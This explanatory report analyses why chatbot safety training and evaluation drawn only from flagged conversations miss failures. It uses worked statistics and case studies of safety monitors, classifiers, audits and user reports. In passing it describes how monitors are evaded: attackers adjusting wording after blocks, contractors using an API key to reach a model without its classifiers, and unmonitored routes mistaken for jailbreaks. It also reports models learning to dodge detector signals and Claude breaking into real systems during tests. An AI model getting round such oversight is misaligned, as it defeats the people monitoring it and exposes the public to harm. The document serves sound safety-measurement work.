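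A company might be able to estimate how much the new examples will affect the model's responses to other prompts by measuring how similar those prompts are to the examples. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) studied models that developed broader bad behaviour after narrow training. In all twelve settings, the effect was weaker on prompts that the original model represented as less similar to the training examples. The same may be true of corrections, but *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) warns that trained tendencies have repeatedly generalised in ways that surprised researchers.

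On this evidence, a biased sample probably matters least for refusals of plainly harmful requests, which seem to carry over well between languages and topics. It probably matters more for corrected answers. A model that learns wine is dangerous with one sleeping pill doesn't learn any facts about other medicines, and it may need separate examples to learn to ask what the user has already taken.

### Generating examples from stable failures

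If a fix does not spread far enough by itself, a company can generate more examples around each failure. Rajbahadur, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Post-Training as Brownfield Maintenance*, describe how they did this for a deployed 7-billion-parameter model that was weak at competitive programming. They call the method failure-driven synthesis, and it was already common in research:

1. Find stable failures. The model attempts each problem nine times, in three runs of three, and only problems that it never solves count.
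2. Extract the concepts. Another model labels each failure with the five concepts most important for solving it, such as dynamic programming.
3. Generate new problems about those concepts. The team generated 41,280, removed near-duplicates and kept the 4,064 that a judge model considered coherent and solvable.
4. Have a stronger model attempt each new problem up to four times, and keep the solutions that pass a syntax check.

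The last step initially produced only 3,412 usable solutions, and the typical problem had none. Some problems had test cases that contradicted the problem's instructions, and the stronger model used many words to recheck the constraints. The team corrected the test cases and restated the constraints before each attempt, which raised the total to 9,697.

The company's training budget was fixed, so these solutions had to replace existing examples. A patch could replace at most 2% of about 650,000 code examples. In the controlled test, the team replaced 3,412, choosing duplicates and alternative answers so that every problem stayed in the training data. The score on the programming problems used to find the failures rose from 12.6% to 15.2%. The score on a second set, which was not used to find them, rose from 42.6% to 48.8%, so the benefit spread beyond the original failures.

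The value of the extra preparation is less certain. A plainer patch of the same size raised the second score by 4.5 points when it replaced old examples but by only 1.1 points when the team added it to them. Rajbahadur and colleagues tested each model 16 times but trained only one model per condition, so some of these differences could be chance variation between training runs.

The rule for stable failures would also need changing for safety. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, it fails all nine attempts with probability

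(1 − *p*)⁹.

If a problem counts as a failure only when the model gets it wrong nine times in a row, a problem the model solves 30% of the time has only a 4% chance of counting. That rule is sensible if the aim is to avoid wasting effort on noise. But a chatbot that gives dangerous advice about pills in one reply out of ten would almost never do so nine times in a row. A safety team should still count those replies as a failure and measure how often they occur.

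For the pill conversation, the extracted concept might be "sedating medicines taken with alcohol". The company could then generate questions about other medicines, other drinks and users who have already taken a dose. A clinician or a judge with a reliable source would have to check the facts in the answers, because a syntax check wouldn't catch factual errors.

### Regression sets

While developing Llama 2, Meta used a regression set to re-test each new candidate model on prompts that had produced violations in the previous round of red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad replies. On average, 90% of these prompts no longer produced violations. But Meta also used data from these rounds in training, so the candidates may have learned some of the test prompts. Meta separately measured how many new prompts that produced violations each tester found per hour. For the 7-billion-parameter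 model, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds.

As the blackmail scenarios showed, a test stops working as a warning once a model has trained on similar items, so keeping exact copies out of training isn't enough. Neuwinger's team split its data by original prompt so that no translation or paraphrase of a test item could enter training. Rajbahadur's team searched its training data for items that resembled test items in wording or meaning.

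*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) shows that models comply with harmful requests more often than they give harmful replies, because some of their answers are safe without being refusals. A grader that checked only for refusals would therefore fail the corrected answer about pills and wine. It would also pass a model that refused everything. The untrained Hausa model could barely write Hausa, which is mostly why it refused every harmful prompt.

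When a test set is small, a good model can be rejected by chance. Rajbahadur's team accepted a patch only if scores on two mathematics tests fell by no more than one percentage point. The scores on one of these tests, 53.33% and 57.78%, match 48 and 52 correct answers out of 90. If the test had 90 attempts, one extra wrong answer would lower the score by 1.1 points, enough for the patch to be rejected.

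A regression score does not estimate how often the model fails in real use. That rate is

Σ (share of conversations of each kind) × (failure rate for that kind).

In a regression set, the share of each kind of conversation depends on which failures the company happened to catch and keep, not on how common that kind is in real use. Suppose half the items are about pills and half are about knives, and a new model fails 10% of the pill items and none of the others, for an overall failure rate of 5%. If pill questions make up one conversation in 100,000, they add only one failure per million conversations. A kind of failure that nobody has flagged doesn't affect the score, however common it is. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its tests on hard cases.

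Even a perfect score on a random sample leaves much uncertainty about rare failures. If a model passed all 100 randomly chosen conversations, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. It would have to pass about 30,000 in a row to rule out a rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence.

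## Selective labels: the theory of learning only from flagged cases

The training examples and the regression set both come from failures that were caught. To describe what such a sample leaves out, let X be a conversation. Let Y be 1 if the chatbot's reply failed and 0 if it was sound, and let D be 1 if a detector, user or reviewer flagged the conversation and 0 otherwise. The company learns Y only when D = 1.

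The company wants to know P(Y = 1 | X), the probability that a conversation like X contains a failure. From reviewed flags, it can estimate only P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the probability that such a conversation contains a failure given that it was flagged. These probabilities can differ greatly, and the company can't measure the difference from flagged conversations alone.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) formalised the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail decisions as an example. A court finds out whether a defendant will miss the next hearing only if the judge releases them, so a program trained on past outcomes learns only about people whom judges released. The problem persists, as D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, because the data for judging a new system come from the system it is supposed to improve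 on.

### What the flag depends on

Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities. With odds meaning the probability of a failure divided by the probability of a sound reply,

odds given X and a flag = odds given X × P(D = 1 | X, Y = 1) / P(D = 1 | X, Y = 0).

The fraction compares how often failures and sound replies are flagged among conversations with the same X. If flagging depends only on X, the fraction is 1 and the flagged conversations give the right probability. If flagging also depends on something outside X that is related to failure, the flagged conversations generally give the wrong probability.

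For example, suppose users often ask when a local pharmacy closes, and the chatbot gives the wrong time in 10% of these conversations. Right and wrong answers look the same in the text. Users press thumbs-down on 20% of the wrong answers, after finding the door locked, and on 1% of the right ones. About 69% of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with 8% of the unflagged ones. A model trained only on the flagged conversations would learn that answers about closing times are usually wrong, and might stop giving them.

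A detector that reads only the conversation doesn't cause this distortion in a model that sees the same text. But detectors often have information that the chatbot lacks when it writes its reply, such as the account's history or the user's next message, which JUICER's satisfaction classifier used.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows how badly selection on outside information can distort what a model learns. The models it studies predict heart disease from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Some heart conditions show clearly on an ECG, but others may not. When a patient's ECG looks normal, doctors order an invasive test mainly if something else worries them, such as the patient's symptoms or blood results. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore appear to be a sign of disease.

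In their simulation, 70% of disease cases leave no trace on the ECG. With the strongest selection they tried, their formulas give these chances of disease:

| | Most normal ECG | Most abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Tested patients | 75% | 56% |
| Untested patients | 14% | 56% |

A model that learned the risks perfectly from tested patients would rank these two untested patients in the wrong order, and more data from tested patients wouldn't help.

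The results from real patients are similar. Schubert and colleagues trained three models on patients who had undergone the invasive test, and measured how often each model ranked a patient with a bad outcome above one without. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients but only 0.381 to 0.478 among untested ones, which is worse than guessing. Part of the drop may be due to using a different outcome measure for untested patients, who have no test result.

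Models for particular conditions, trained on another hospital's patients, help to separate the explanations. On the same untested patients, models for three types of heart attack scored 0.680 to 0.709, while a model for unstable angina, which can occur without ECG changes, scored 0.310. This fits the proposed mechanism, although one of the three heart attack types can also occur with a normal ECG.

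The errors in the pharmacy answers resemble the hidden heart disease because nothing in the text reveals them. A model trained to predict failures from user reports could rate plain factual answers as riskier than visibly bad replies.

### Conversations that never draw a flag

Even if flags depend only on the text, the company needs some chance of a flag for every kind of conversation. Statisticians call this condition positivity:

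P(D = 1 | X) > 0 for every X.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that when people select cases by predicting the outcome, it is rarely reasonable to assume that every kind of case has some chance of being selected. In New Hampshire, for instance, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If judges never release such defendants, a program has none of their outcomes to learn from and can only extrapolate from other defendants.

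They tested the consequences with data from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers decide which calls to investigate, and the researchers used outcomes only for the investigated cases. In one experiment, they altered the data so that workers confidently and correctly dismissed many cases. A model trained on the investigated cases did badly on the dismissed ones, but testing it only on investigated cases didn't reveal this. In the unaltered data, workers had dismissed few cases with high confidence, and the model's predictions for those cases agreed fairly well with the workers' decisions. So missing labels don't always do harm, but researchers can't tell whether they do from the labelled cases alone.

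In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) describe a lending practice called "known good-bad", in which a lender trains and tests a model on approved borrowers as if they represented all applicants. They warn that this can be highly misleading, particularly for comparisons between groups. A chatbot company does much the same if it tests a new model only on conversations that its old detector flagged.

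### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers described this problem decades before computer scientists did. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) traces the names "work-up bias" and "verification bias" to papers by Ransohoff and Feinstein in 1978 and by Begg and Greenes in 1983. A definitive test such as a biopsy can be costly, risky or unpleasant, so doctors often reserve it for patients with a positive result on a simpler test. Sometimes they have no alternative. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a scan for cancer that has spread. Doctors can biopsy a hotspot on the scan, but if there isn't one, they don't know where to biopsy.

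In an example from Alonzo, 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A screening test detects 80 of them and gives 90 false alarms. Doctors verify every positive result but only one in ten negative results, so they learn about all 80 detected cases but only two of the 20 missed ones. If they used only the verified patients, they would calculate the test's recall (called sensitivity in medicine) as 80 out of 82, or 98%, when it is actually 80%.

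The error can be much larger in practice. In a study of 487 patients with chest pain, only 78 had the definitive test, and a heart ultrasound appeared to detect 74.1% of cases of coronary artery disease. Begg and Greenes's correction lowered the estimate to 24.0%. The correction assumes that doctors chose whom to test based only on the ultrasound result. De Groot and colleagues point out that nobody can check this assumption from the data.

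Precision is easier to measure. In the example with 1,000 patients, it is 47% whether doctors verify everyone or only some, because it depends only on patients with a positive result. A company that reviews every flag can likewise measure its detector's precision without learning anything about its recall. All the failures it knows about carry flags, so recall appears to be 100%. If reviewers open only the flags that look most serious, the precision estimate can also be too high, because those flags probably include a larger share of real failures than the rest.

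Chatbot conversations resemble the medical case more than the bail case. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether that person would have come to court. But a patient who never has a biopsy still either has the disease or doesn't, and an unflagged conversation still contains a good or bad reply. If the company has kept the text, a reviewer can read it. If a live filter stopped the chatbot from replying, there is no reply to judge, although the company could run the model again on the same prompt.

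Finding failures in unflagged conversations takes a lot of work because they are so rare. Cronin and Vickers (2008) show in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* how unstable estimates based on a few missed cases can be. In their example of 500 screened patients, doctors verify 40 of the 400 negative results. The test's estimated sensitivity is 77% if they find two missed cases and 87% if they find one.

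The same difficulty arises on a larger scale with the invented chatbot, whose detector has a true recall of 80%. Reviewers who read 100,000 of its unflagged conversations would expect to find two failures. About one time in seven, they would find none and estimate the detector's recall at 100%. If they found four, they would estimate it at 67%.

### Explicit and indirect failures

A detector's overall recall can hide large differences between kinds of failure. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* describes a similar problem in medicine, where a patient's decision to see a doctor may depend on money and on how severe the symptoms are. The survey calls the chance that a true case receives a label, given its features, the propensity score. For flagged conversations, this is

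e(X) = P(D = 1 | X, Y = 1),

which is the detector's recall for conversations like X.

Suppose 800 of the invented chatbot's 1,000 failures are explicit, such as a reply that tells the user how many sleeping pills to take with wine. The other 200 are indirect, such as a story in which a character gives the same advice. The detector catches 95% of the explicit failures (760) and 20% of the indirect ones (40). Its overall recall is still 80%, but 760 of the 800 failures available for training, or 95%, are explicit.

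Assume that retraining then removes 90% of explicit failures and 10% of indirect ones. These rates are illustrative, not measurements.

| | Before retraining | After retraining | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit failures | 800 | 80 | 90% |
| Indirect failures | 200 | 180 | 10% |
| All failures | 1,000 | 260 | 74% |
| Flagged failures | 800 | 112 | 86% |
| Share of failures missed | 20% | 57% | |

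The company would see only the 86% fall in flagged failures. Both overall figures are weighted averages of the same two reductions, but explicit failures count for more among the flagged ones:

flagged failures: 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 10% = 86%

all failures: 0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 10% = 74%.

Counting only flagged failures overstates the improvement here because retraining works best on the failures that the detector catches best. If retraining worked better on indirect failures, the count would understate the improvement.

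The 10% figure may be too low for plainly harmful requests, because refusals often carried over widely in the experiments described earlier. The next table varies this rate and keeps everything else the same.

| Indirect failures removed | Fall in flagged failures | Fall in all failures | Failures remaining | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 74% | 260 | 57% |
| 50% | 88% | 82% | 180 | 47% |
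| 90% | 90% | 90% | 100 | 20% |

The fall in flagged failures varies by only four percentage points, a difference that could easily come from chance or from inconsistent reviewing.

Retraining also makes the remaining failures harder to find. In the 10% case, if the detector still produces about 10,000 false alarms, its precision falls from 7% to about 1%, and reviewers have to open about 90 flagged conversations to find one failure. The company might then raise the detector's threshold to save work, which could further lower its recall for indirect failures. Training a model against a detector can also make the detector less informative, because the model may learn to avoid the signs the detector responds to without correcting the fault.

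### Repeated rounds

Companies repeat this process, and the flags from one round can influence which conversations they check in the next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed a similar loop in software that uses crime records to decide where to send police patrols. Patrols discover crime only where they go, and their discoveries enter the records that direct later patrols.

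The basic model has one police officer, two areas and an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each area. Each day, the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour to the urn. The goal is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. The software never learns that the areas are alike. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the second area eventually gets all the patrols, although its proper share is only 52%. When *n* is the number of balls for each area and *λ* is its crime rate, the chance that the next added ball belongs to area A is

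*n*ₐ*λ*ₐ / (*n*ₐ*λ*ₐ + *n*ᵦ*λ*ᵦ),

where B is the other area. The number of balls already in the urn therefore affects the estimate as well as the crime rate. In a simulation with data from Oakland, California, an area that should have received 57% of the patrols ended up with all of them.

Crime reports from residents soften this effect because they come in whether or not the police are present. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the area with the 11% crime rate about 54% of patrols, close to its proper share. With crime rates of 10% and 30%, the second area gets 82% of patrols instead of its proper 75%. These results assume that reports reflect the true crime rates, which the researchers acknowledge is generous. Their correction discounts discoveries from heavily patrolled areas.

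A chatbot company could create a similar loop by dividing its reviewers' time according to how many failures of each kind they had confirmed. In the example, explicit failures would get 95% of that time although they make up 80% of all failures, and the next count would overrepresent them again. Retraining the detector on its own confirmed flags could have the same effect. User reports would help less than residents' reports do in the urn model, since users are more likely to notice and report some failures than others. A random sample of unflagged conversations would be closer to the urn model's assumptions.

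However, retraining a chatbot removes failures, whereas patrols in the urn model do not reduce crime. Explicit failures therefore become rarer. If all the rates in the example stayed the same, the indirect share of flagged failures would rise from 5% to 32% after one round of retraining and to 81% after two. The company would then notice that most flagged failures were indirect and could concentrate on them. By then, though, the detector would be missing 76% of all remaining failures. If the detector caught no indirect failures, they would never appear in the training data, however many rounds the company ran.

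### Whether a biased sample produces a biased model

A model trained on biased selections does not always inherit the bias. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) considers police officers who decide which pedestrians to search for contraband, and software that learns from the search results to predict who is carrying it. Officers who are biased against African Americans search them on weaker suspicion. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, more biased officers lead the software to give African Americans lower risk scores.

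A hypothetical example shows why. A group of pedestrians all look the same in the police records, but officers can also see how they behave. A third of them have a 5% chance of carrying contraband, a third have a 20% chance and a third have a 50% chance, for an average of 25%. If officers search only the most suspicious third, they find contraband in half of their searches, and the software learns a risk of 50% for the whole group. If they also search the middle third, the software learns a risk of 35%. If they search everyone, it learns the correct figure of 25%. The extra searches are unfair to the people searched, but they correct the software's overestimate.

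Rambachan and Roth found the same pattern in simulations based on New York police searches. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a detector with an unusually low threshold for conversations about medicines. It would flag many good replies, and a model trained on the reviewers' verdicts would learn that most replies on the subject are fine. The model would learn this only if the company kept the false alarms as examples of good replies instead of discarding them.

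The proof depends on several conditions, and flagged conversations meet only some of them. They meet the condition that the company learns the outcome only for selected cases. Another condition is that the decision to flag uses information missing from the training data. Many user reports meet this condition, but a detector that reads only the text does not. Such a detector's threshold doesn't distort the estimates for conversations it sometimes flags, so there is no bias to reverse.

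Another condition is that the police judge each person's risk correctly, apart from random errors, and are biased only in the threshold they apply. The detector, however, misses indirect failures, such as dangerous advice in a story, because it scores those conversations too low. Lowering the threshold for stories would help only if their scores still separated bad replies from good ones. The proof also assumes that the outcome labels are unbiased, but reviewers can misjudge replies in a consistent direction, especially if they rely on a model with the same blind spot as the chatbot.

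Finally, the result depends on how the company uses the unselected cases. Rambachan and Roth show that software does inherit the officers' bias if it learns to predict whom they will search, or if it treats everyone they didn't search as carrying nothing. A company would make the first mistake by training a new detector to copy the old one's flags, and the second by treating every unflagged conversation as sound. In the second case, the new detector would learn

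P(Y = 1 and D = 1 | X) = e(X) × P(Y = 1 | X).

For replies that were certainly failures, the new detector would score explicit ones at 95% and indirect ones at 20%. It would reproduce the old detector's blind spot even if reviewers had judged every flag correctly.

The chatbot learns from replacement replies, not from estimates of risk. Biased selection changes which conversations receive a replacement, but it doesn't necessarily make the replacements worse. Reviewers can still write good replies for the 40 indirect failures when the data also includes 760 explicit examples, but 40 may be too few, especially for corrected answers.

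## Measurements of the failures that flags miss

Most published measurements of missed failures compare one detector with another. A few come from companies that searched old transcripts after discovering that part of their traffic had gone unmonitored.

### Self-assessment and the 78% figure

In Anthropic's self-assessment, Claude judges each conversation right after it replies. Zhang and colleagues compared the self-assessment flags on Claude Fable 5 with those of a stronger classifier, a language model given written instructions. At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

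The 78% measures agreement between two detectors, not recall, because it leaves out the harmful conversations that the stronger classifier misses. Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful, and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them with no false alarms. Self-assessment then flags 624 of the 800, and its recall depends on how many of the other 200 it flags.

| Share of the other 200 that self-assessment flags | Harmful conversations flagged | Recall |
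|---|---|---|
| 0% | 624 | 62% |
| 20% | 664 | 66% |
| 100% | 824 | 82% |

False alarms by the stronger classifier would also distort the comparison, because it would count a miss whenever self-assessment correctly left one of those conversations unflagged. If self-assessment flagged a harmful conversation that the stronger classifier had missed, the comparison would count that as a false positive.

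Claude's self-assessment and the classifier in the comparison are likely to miss some of the same conversations because of how Anthropic trained self-assessment. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system from 凤凰网, says that a more capable teacher model, Claude Mythos Preview, applied the full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for, among other things, giving priority scores close to the teacher's. Claude therefore misses what the teacher misses. If the classifier resembles the teacher, it probably misses many of the same conversations.

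Recall also depends heavily on the size of the model. 凤凰网 reports that in a test of four sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations at a 1% false-positive rate and the largest caught 96%. Two companies using the same method could collect very different training data from the same traffic. Anthropic also tried removing all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the detector's training, and its recall for those harms hardly fell. This is encouraging, but both harms are familiar enough that the underlying model would know about them anyway.

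Detection is harder when users are trying to evade it. Self-assessment used as a live filter reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers can learn from a block which wording to change. Anthropic instead runs self-assessment in the background and groups the flags by customer every night.

Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. In one sweep, it found more than 100,000 severe violations involving child abuse from a single API customer. Discoveries like this show that a company's other detectors have missed a great deal, but they don't establish any detector's recall, because nobody knows how much misuse every detector missed. They may also yield few training examples, since Claude may have refused some of the requests and many of the rest are probably near-duplicates.

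Published case studies can't supply the missing total either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its cases as the most notable and novel the company has identified, not as typical misuse.

Some detectors work in stages, which can hide misses from anyone who tests only the last stage. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a cheap classifier that screens every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. For such a pair,

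overall recall = recall of the cheap classifier × recall of the accurate one on what it receives.

If the lightweight classifier catches 85% of harmful exchanges and the accurate one catches 95% of those, overall recall is 81%. A test on only the traffic that reaches the accurate classifier would show 95%. Anthropic can reduce this loss by letting the lightweight classifier flag more readily, since a false alarm there only leads to another check.

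Tests on invented prompts avoid the problem of unknown labels. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that a classifier caught 94.8% of test queries about nuclear weapons and produced no false positives. Anthropic built the test from warning signs that the US National Nuclear Security Administration had compiled during a year of red teaming. The 94.8% is the true recall for those prompts, but the classifier also learned from similar prompts, and users may ask in ways the experts didn't foresee.

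Independent researchers have had little chance to check such figures on live systems. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* proposes a framework for evaluating misuse detectors but notes that its researchers had no access to frontier companies' monitoring systems.

### Topic clusters compared with flags

In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) checked Anthropic's older safety classifiers for errors, topic by topic. Clio uses a model to summarise each conversation, groups similar summaries into clusters and gives each cluster a title. The researchers took a random sample of Claude.ai conversations, both flagged and unflagged, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score each from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. They then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

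The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, so one accounted for about half of the variation in the other. The researchers found errors in both directions where the measures disagreed. The classifiers often flagged job applications, perhaps because the personal details in a CV resembled an attempt to track someone. They also flagged questions about computer security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

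The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, though Anthropic's rules prohibit translating such text just as they prohibit writing it. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. If Anthropic had drawn its safety data only from these flags, the data would have underrepresented translations and role-play.

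The 31% would be the classifiers' recall only if every conversation in the cluster broke the rules. If half of them did, and all the flagged conversations were among them, recall would be 62%. Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's scores as the truth, so the comparison could not reveal harm that both Claude and the classifiers missed. They note that a missed flag does not mean Claude gave a harmful reply, since it may have refused, and that Anthropic had other classifiers outside the study.

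Clio also found a coordinated spam operation in which no single conversation broke the rules. Many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic, a pattern visible only across conversations. Anthropic removed the accounts. Rewriting Claude's replies would not have helped, because nothing was wrong with them.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that rare failures are a weak point of the method. Suppose a cluster contains 10,000 harmless questions about medicines, and 30 of the answers give dangerous advice about taking sleeping pills with wine. If those 30 conversations score 5 and the rest score 1, the cluster's average is 1.012 instead of 1, so an analyst comparing clusters would have no reason to open this one.

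### Traffic that no detector scanned

Anthropic pays contractors, through outside vendors, to chat with its models and rate their replies. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on this traffic from May 2025 to April 2026, as the company disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off blocking and logging, so no exchanges went to review.

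During those eleven months, a contractor's conversation could not receive a biology flag, just as a refusal could not appear in Shopify's log of successful queries. A count of flags would therefore have been the same however much dangerous biology the contractors asked for.

Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people had sent during the period. The scan marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

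| Origin of the transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | Not given |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Other | 62 | All |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read, although a handful of conversations covered topics with both legitimate and harmful uses. They read all of the 62, but only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. Finding no bad transcripts in that sample means, at 95% confidence, that there could still be up to about 35 among the 378. This matters because Anthropic says a threat actor could probably have got hired as a red-teamer before April 2026, and that person's requests for dangerous material would have looked like part of the job. Claude Sonnet 5 may also have missed harmful conversations that nobody then read.

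Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it says the discovery makes "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the report, thezvi says there is a good chance that people who say they got past the classifiers found a route where the classifiers weren't running, and so didn't need a jailbreak.

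Anthropic had a similar problem when it searched for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. Later, while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, Anthropic discovered that its method of choosing transcripts had left out a set in which Claude also had access. That set contained a fourth incident, which even a perfect detector would have missed because the transcript was never scanned.

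### What users report and what they don't

User reports can reveal failures that detectors miss. Claude users can press thumbs-down or email Anthropic's safety team, according to ConductAtlas, but AI companies publish little about who does so. The BlenderBot figures are still among the most detailed, and they suggest that users rated only 5–6% of messages and flagged about 6% of the bad replies.

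A user has to notice a failure, object to it and take the trouble to report it. The chance of a report is therefore

P(notices) × P(objects, having noticed) × P(reports, having objected).

The next table uses invented probabilities for three of the earlier examples.

| Failure | Notices | Objects | Reports | Reports per 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a harmless question about knives | 100% | 90% | 10% | 90 |
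| Bad advice about pills and wine | 10% | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| Help slipping a sedative into someone's drink | 100% | 1% | 10% | 1 |

If both failures were equally common, the company would receive 90 complaints about knives for every complaint about drugging someone. If it trained only on reports, it would mostly teach the model to refuse less.

Some evidence supports the low figure in the last row. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that users tended to praise a model for going along with an improper request. In a similar case on Anthropic's contractor platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview without its biology classifiers. They had no reason to report the unrestricted replies they got. The access route stayed open for several weeks until an outsider tipped off the company, according to The Next Web.

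Users may also fail to report harm because they believe what the chatbot told them. Someone whose false belief it has just confirmed, for example, is unlikely to press thumbs-down. In *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, Anthropic ran classifiers over about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations to find cases in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The classifiers rated about one conversation in 1,300 as having severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality.

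These rates measure potential harm rather than confirmed harm, and they include the classifiers' mistakes. One in 1,300 is about 0.077%, so if the classifiers wrongly rated 0.05% of ordinary conversations as severe, about two thirds of the severe cases would be false alarms. If they missed many real cases, the true rate could be higher. OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of a mental health crisis are uncertain for the same reasons.

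### Random audits

The most direct way to estimate misses is to have people read a random sample of unflagged conversations. The invented chatbot's 200 missed failures are about one per 50,000 conversations, so reviewers would have to read about 500,000 conversations to find ten failures. At one minute each, that would take more than 8,000 hours.

Finding ten misses in the sample would still give only a rough estimate of the total. The sample covers about a twentieth of the traffic, so each miss found represents about 20 overall. If the sample is random, the 95% confidence interval for the total is about 96 to 367 misses, which means the detector's recall could be anywhere from 69% to 89%.

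Even rare mistakes by reviewers can outnumber the real failures. If reviewers wrongly mark one sound reply in 1,000 as a failure, the 500,000 conversations will produce about 500 false failures alongside the ten real ones. Someone would have to reread each apparent failure, preferably more than once, before the company counted it or wrote a replacement reply.

A company can find missed failures faster by looking where they are most common. Many detectors score each conversation and flag those above a threshold. For example, 120 of the 200 missed failures might be among the 100,000 conversations that scored just below the threshold.

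| Unflagged conversations | Number | Missed failures | Reviews needed to find ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 100,000 | 120 | About 8,300 |
| Further below | 9,889,201 | 80 | About 1.2 million |
| All | 9,989,201 | 200 | About 500,000 |

Reading conversations just below the threshold is about 60 times as efficient, so it is a good way to collect new training examples, but it gives a poor estimate of recall unless reviewers also sample the rest. A company that read only those conversations would conclude that it had missed 120 failures and that its recall was 87%. It would not find the other 80, which are the ones the detector is worst at recognizing, such as dangerous advice inside a story.

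To estimate the total, reviewers can sample both groups at different rates and weight what they find:

estimated misses = Σ (conversations in the group / conversations read) × failures found.

If reviewers read 50,000 conversations just below the threshold and 450,000 lower-scoring ones, they would expect to find 60 failures in the first group, each representing two failures in the full set, and three or four in the second, each representing about 22. The standard error of the estimated number of misses would be about 42, compared with about 62 for a simple random sample of the same size. The improvement is modest because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the lower-scoring conversations, where reviewers still find very few failures.

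A language model could read far more of this traffic than people can. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so 10 million would have cost about $4,900 at the same rate. If people then read only the conversations the model picked out, they would miss the failures it overlooked instead of the ones the detector overlooked. They would still have to read a random sample of the rest.

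An audit also covers only conversations that the company can read. For example, Anthropic would need the help of its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards customers to draw a random sample from the data they keep in their own cloud.

### Estimating misses from two sources

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and releasing them, then checking how many fish in a later catch have marks. If a tenth of the later catch is marked, the original catch was probably about a tenth of the lake's fish. The method, capture-recapture, also works with two lists of confirmed failures. If the lists contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ failures, with *m* on both, the estimated total is

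*n*₁*n*₂ / *m*.

Suppose the invented chatbot's detector finds 800 real failures and users report 100, with 90 on both lists. The detector caught 90% of what users reported, so if it caught 90% of everything, the total would be

800 × 100 / 90 ≈ 889.

The true total is 1,000. The formula assumes that a failure's chance of getting a user report doesn't depend on whether the detector caught it. Here, users reported 90 of the 800 failures that the detector caught (11%) but only 10 of the 200 it missed (5%). Both sources tend to catch the same obvious cases, so the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. The two lists together contain 810 different failures, so the company would think that 79 more remained when there were 190.

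The previous section's 800 explicit and 200 indirect failures can explain this result exactly. If users report about 11.7% of the explicit failures and 3.3% of the indirect ones, independently of the detector, the expected numbers are:

| | Detector finds | User reports | On both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 760 | 93.3 | 88.7 | 800 |
| Indirect | 40 | 6.7 | 1.3 | 200 |
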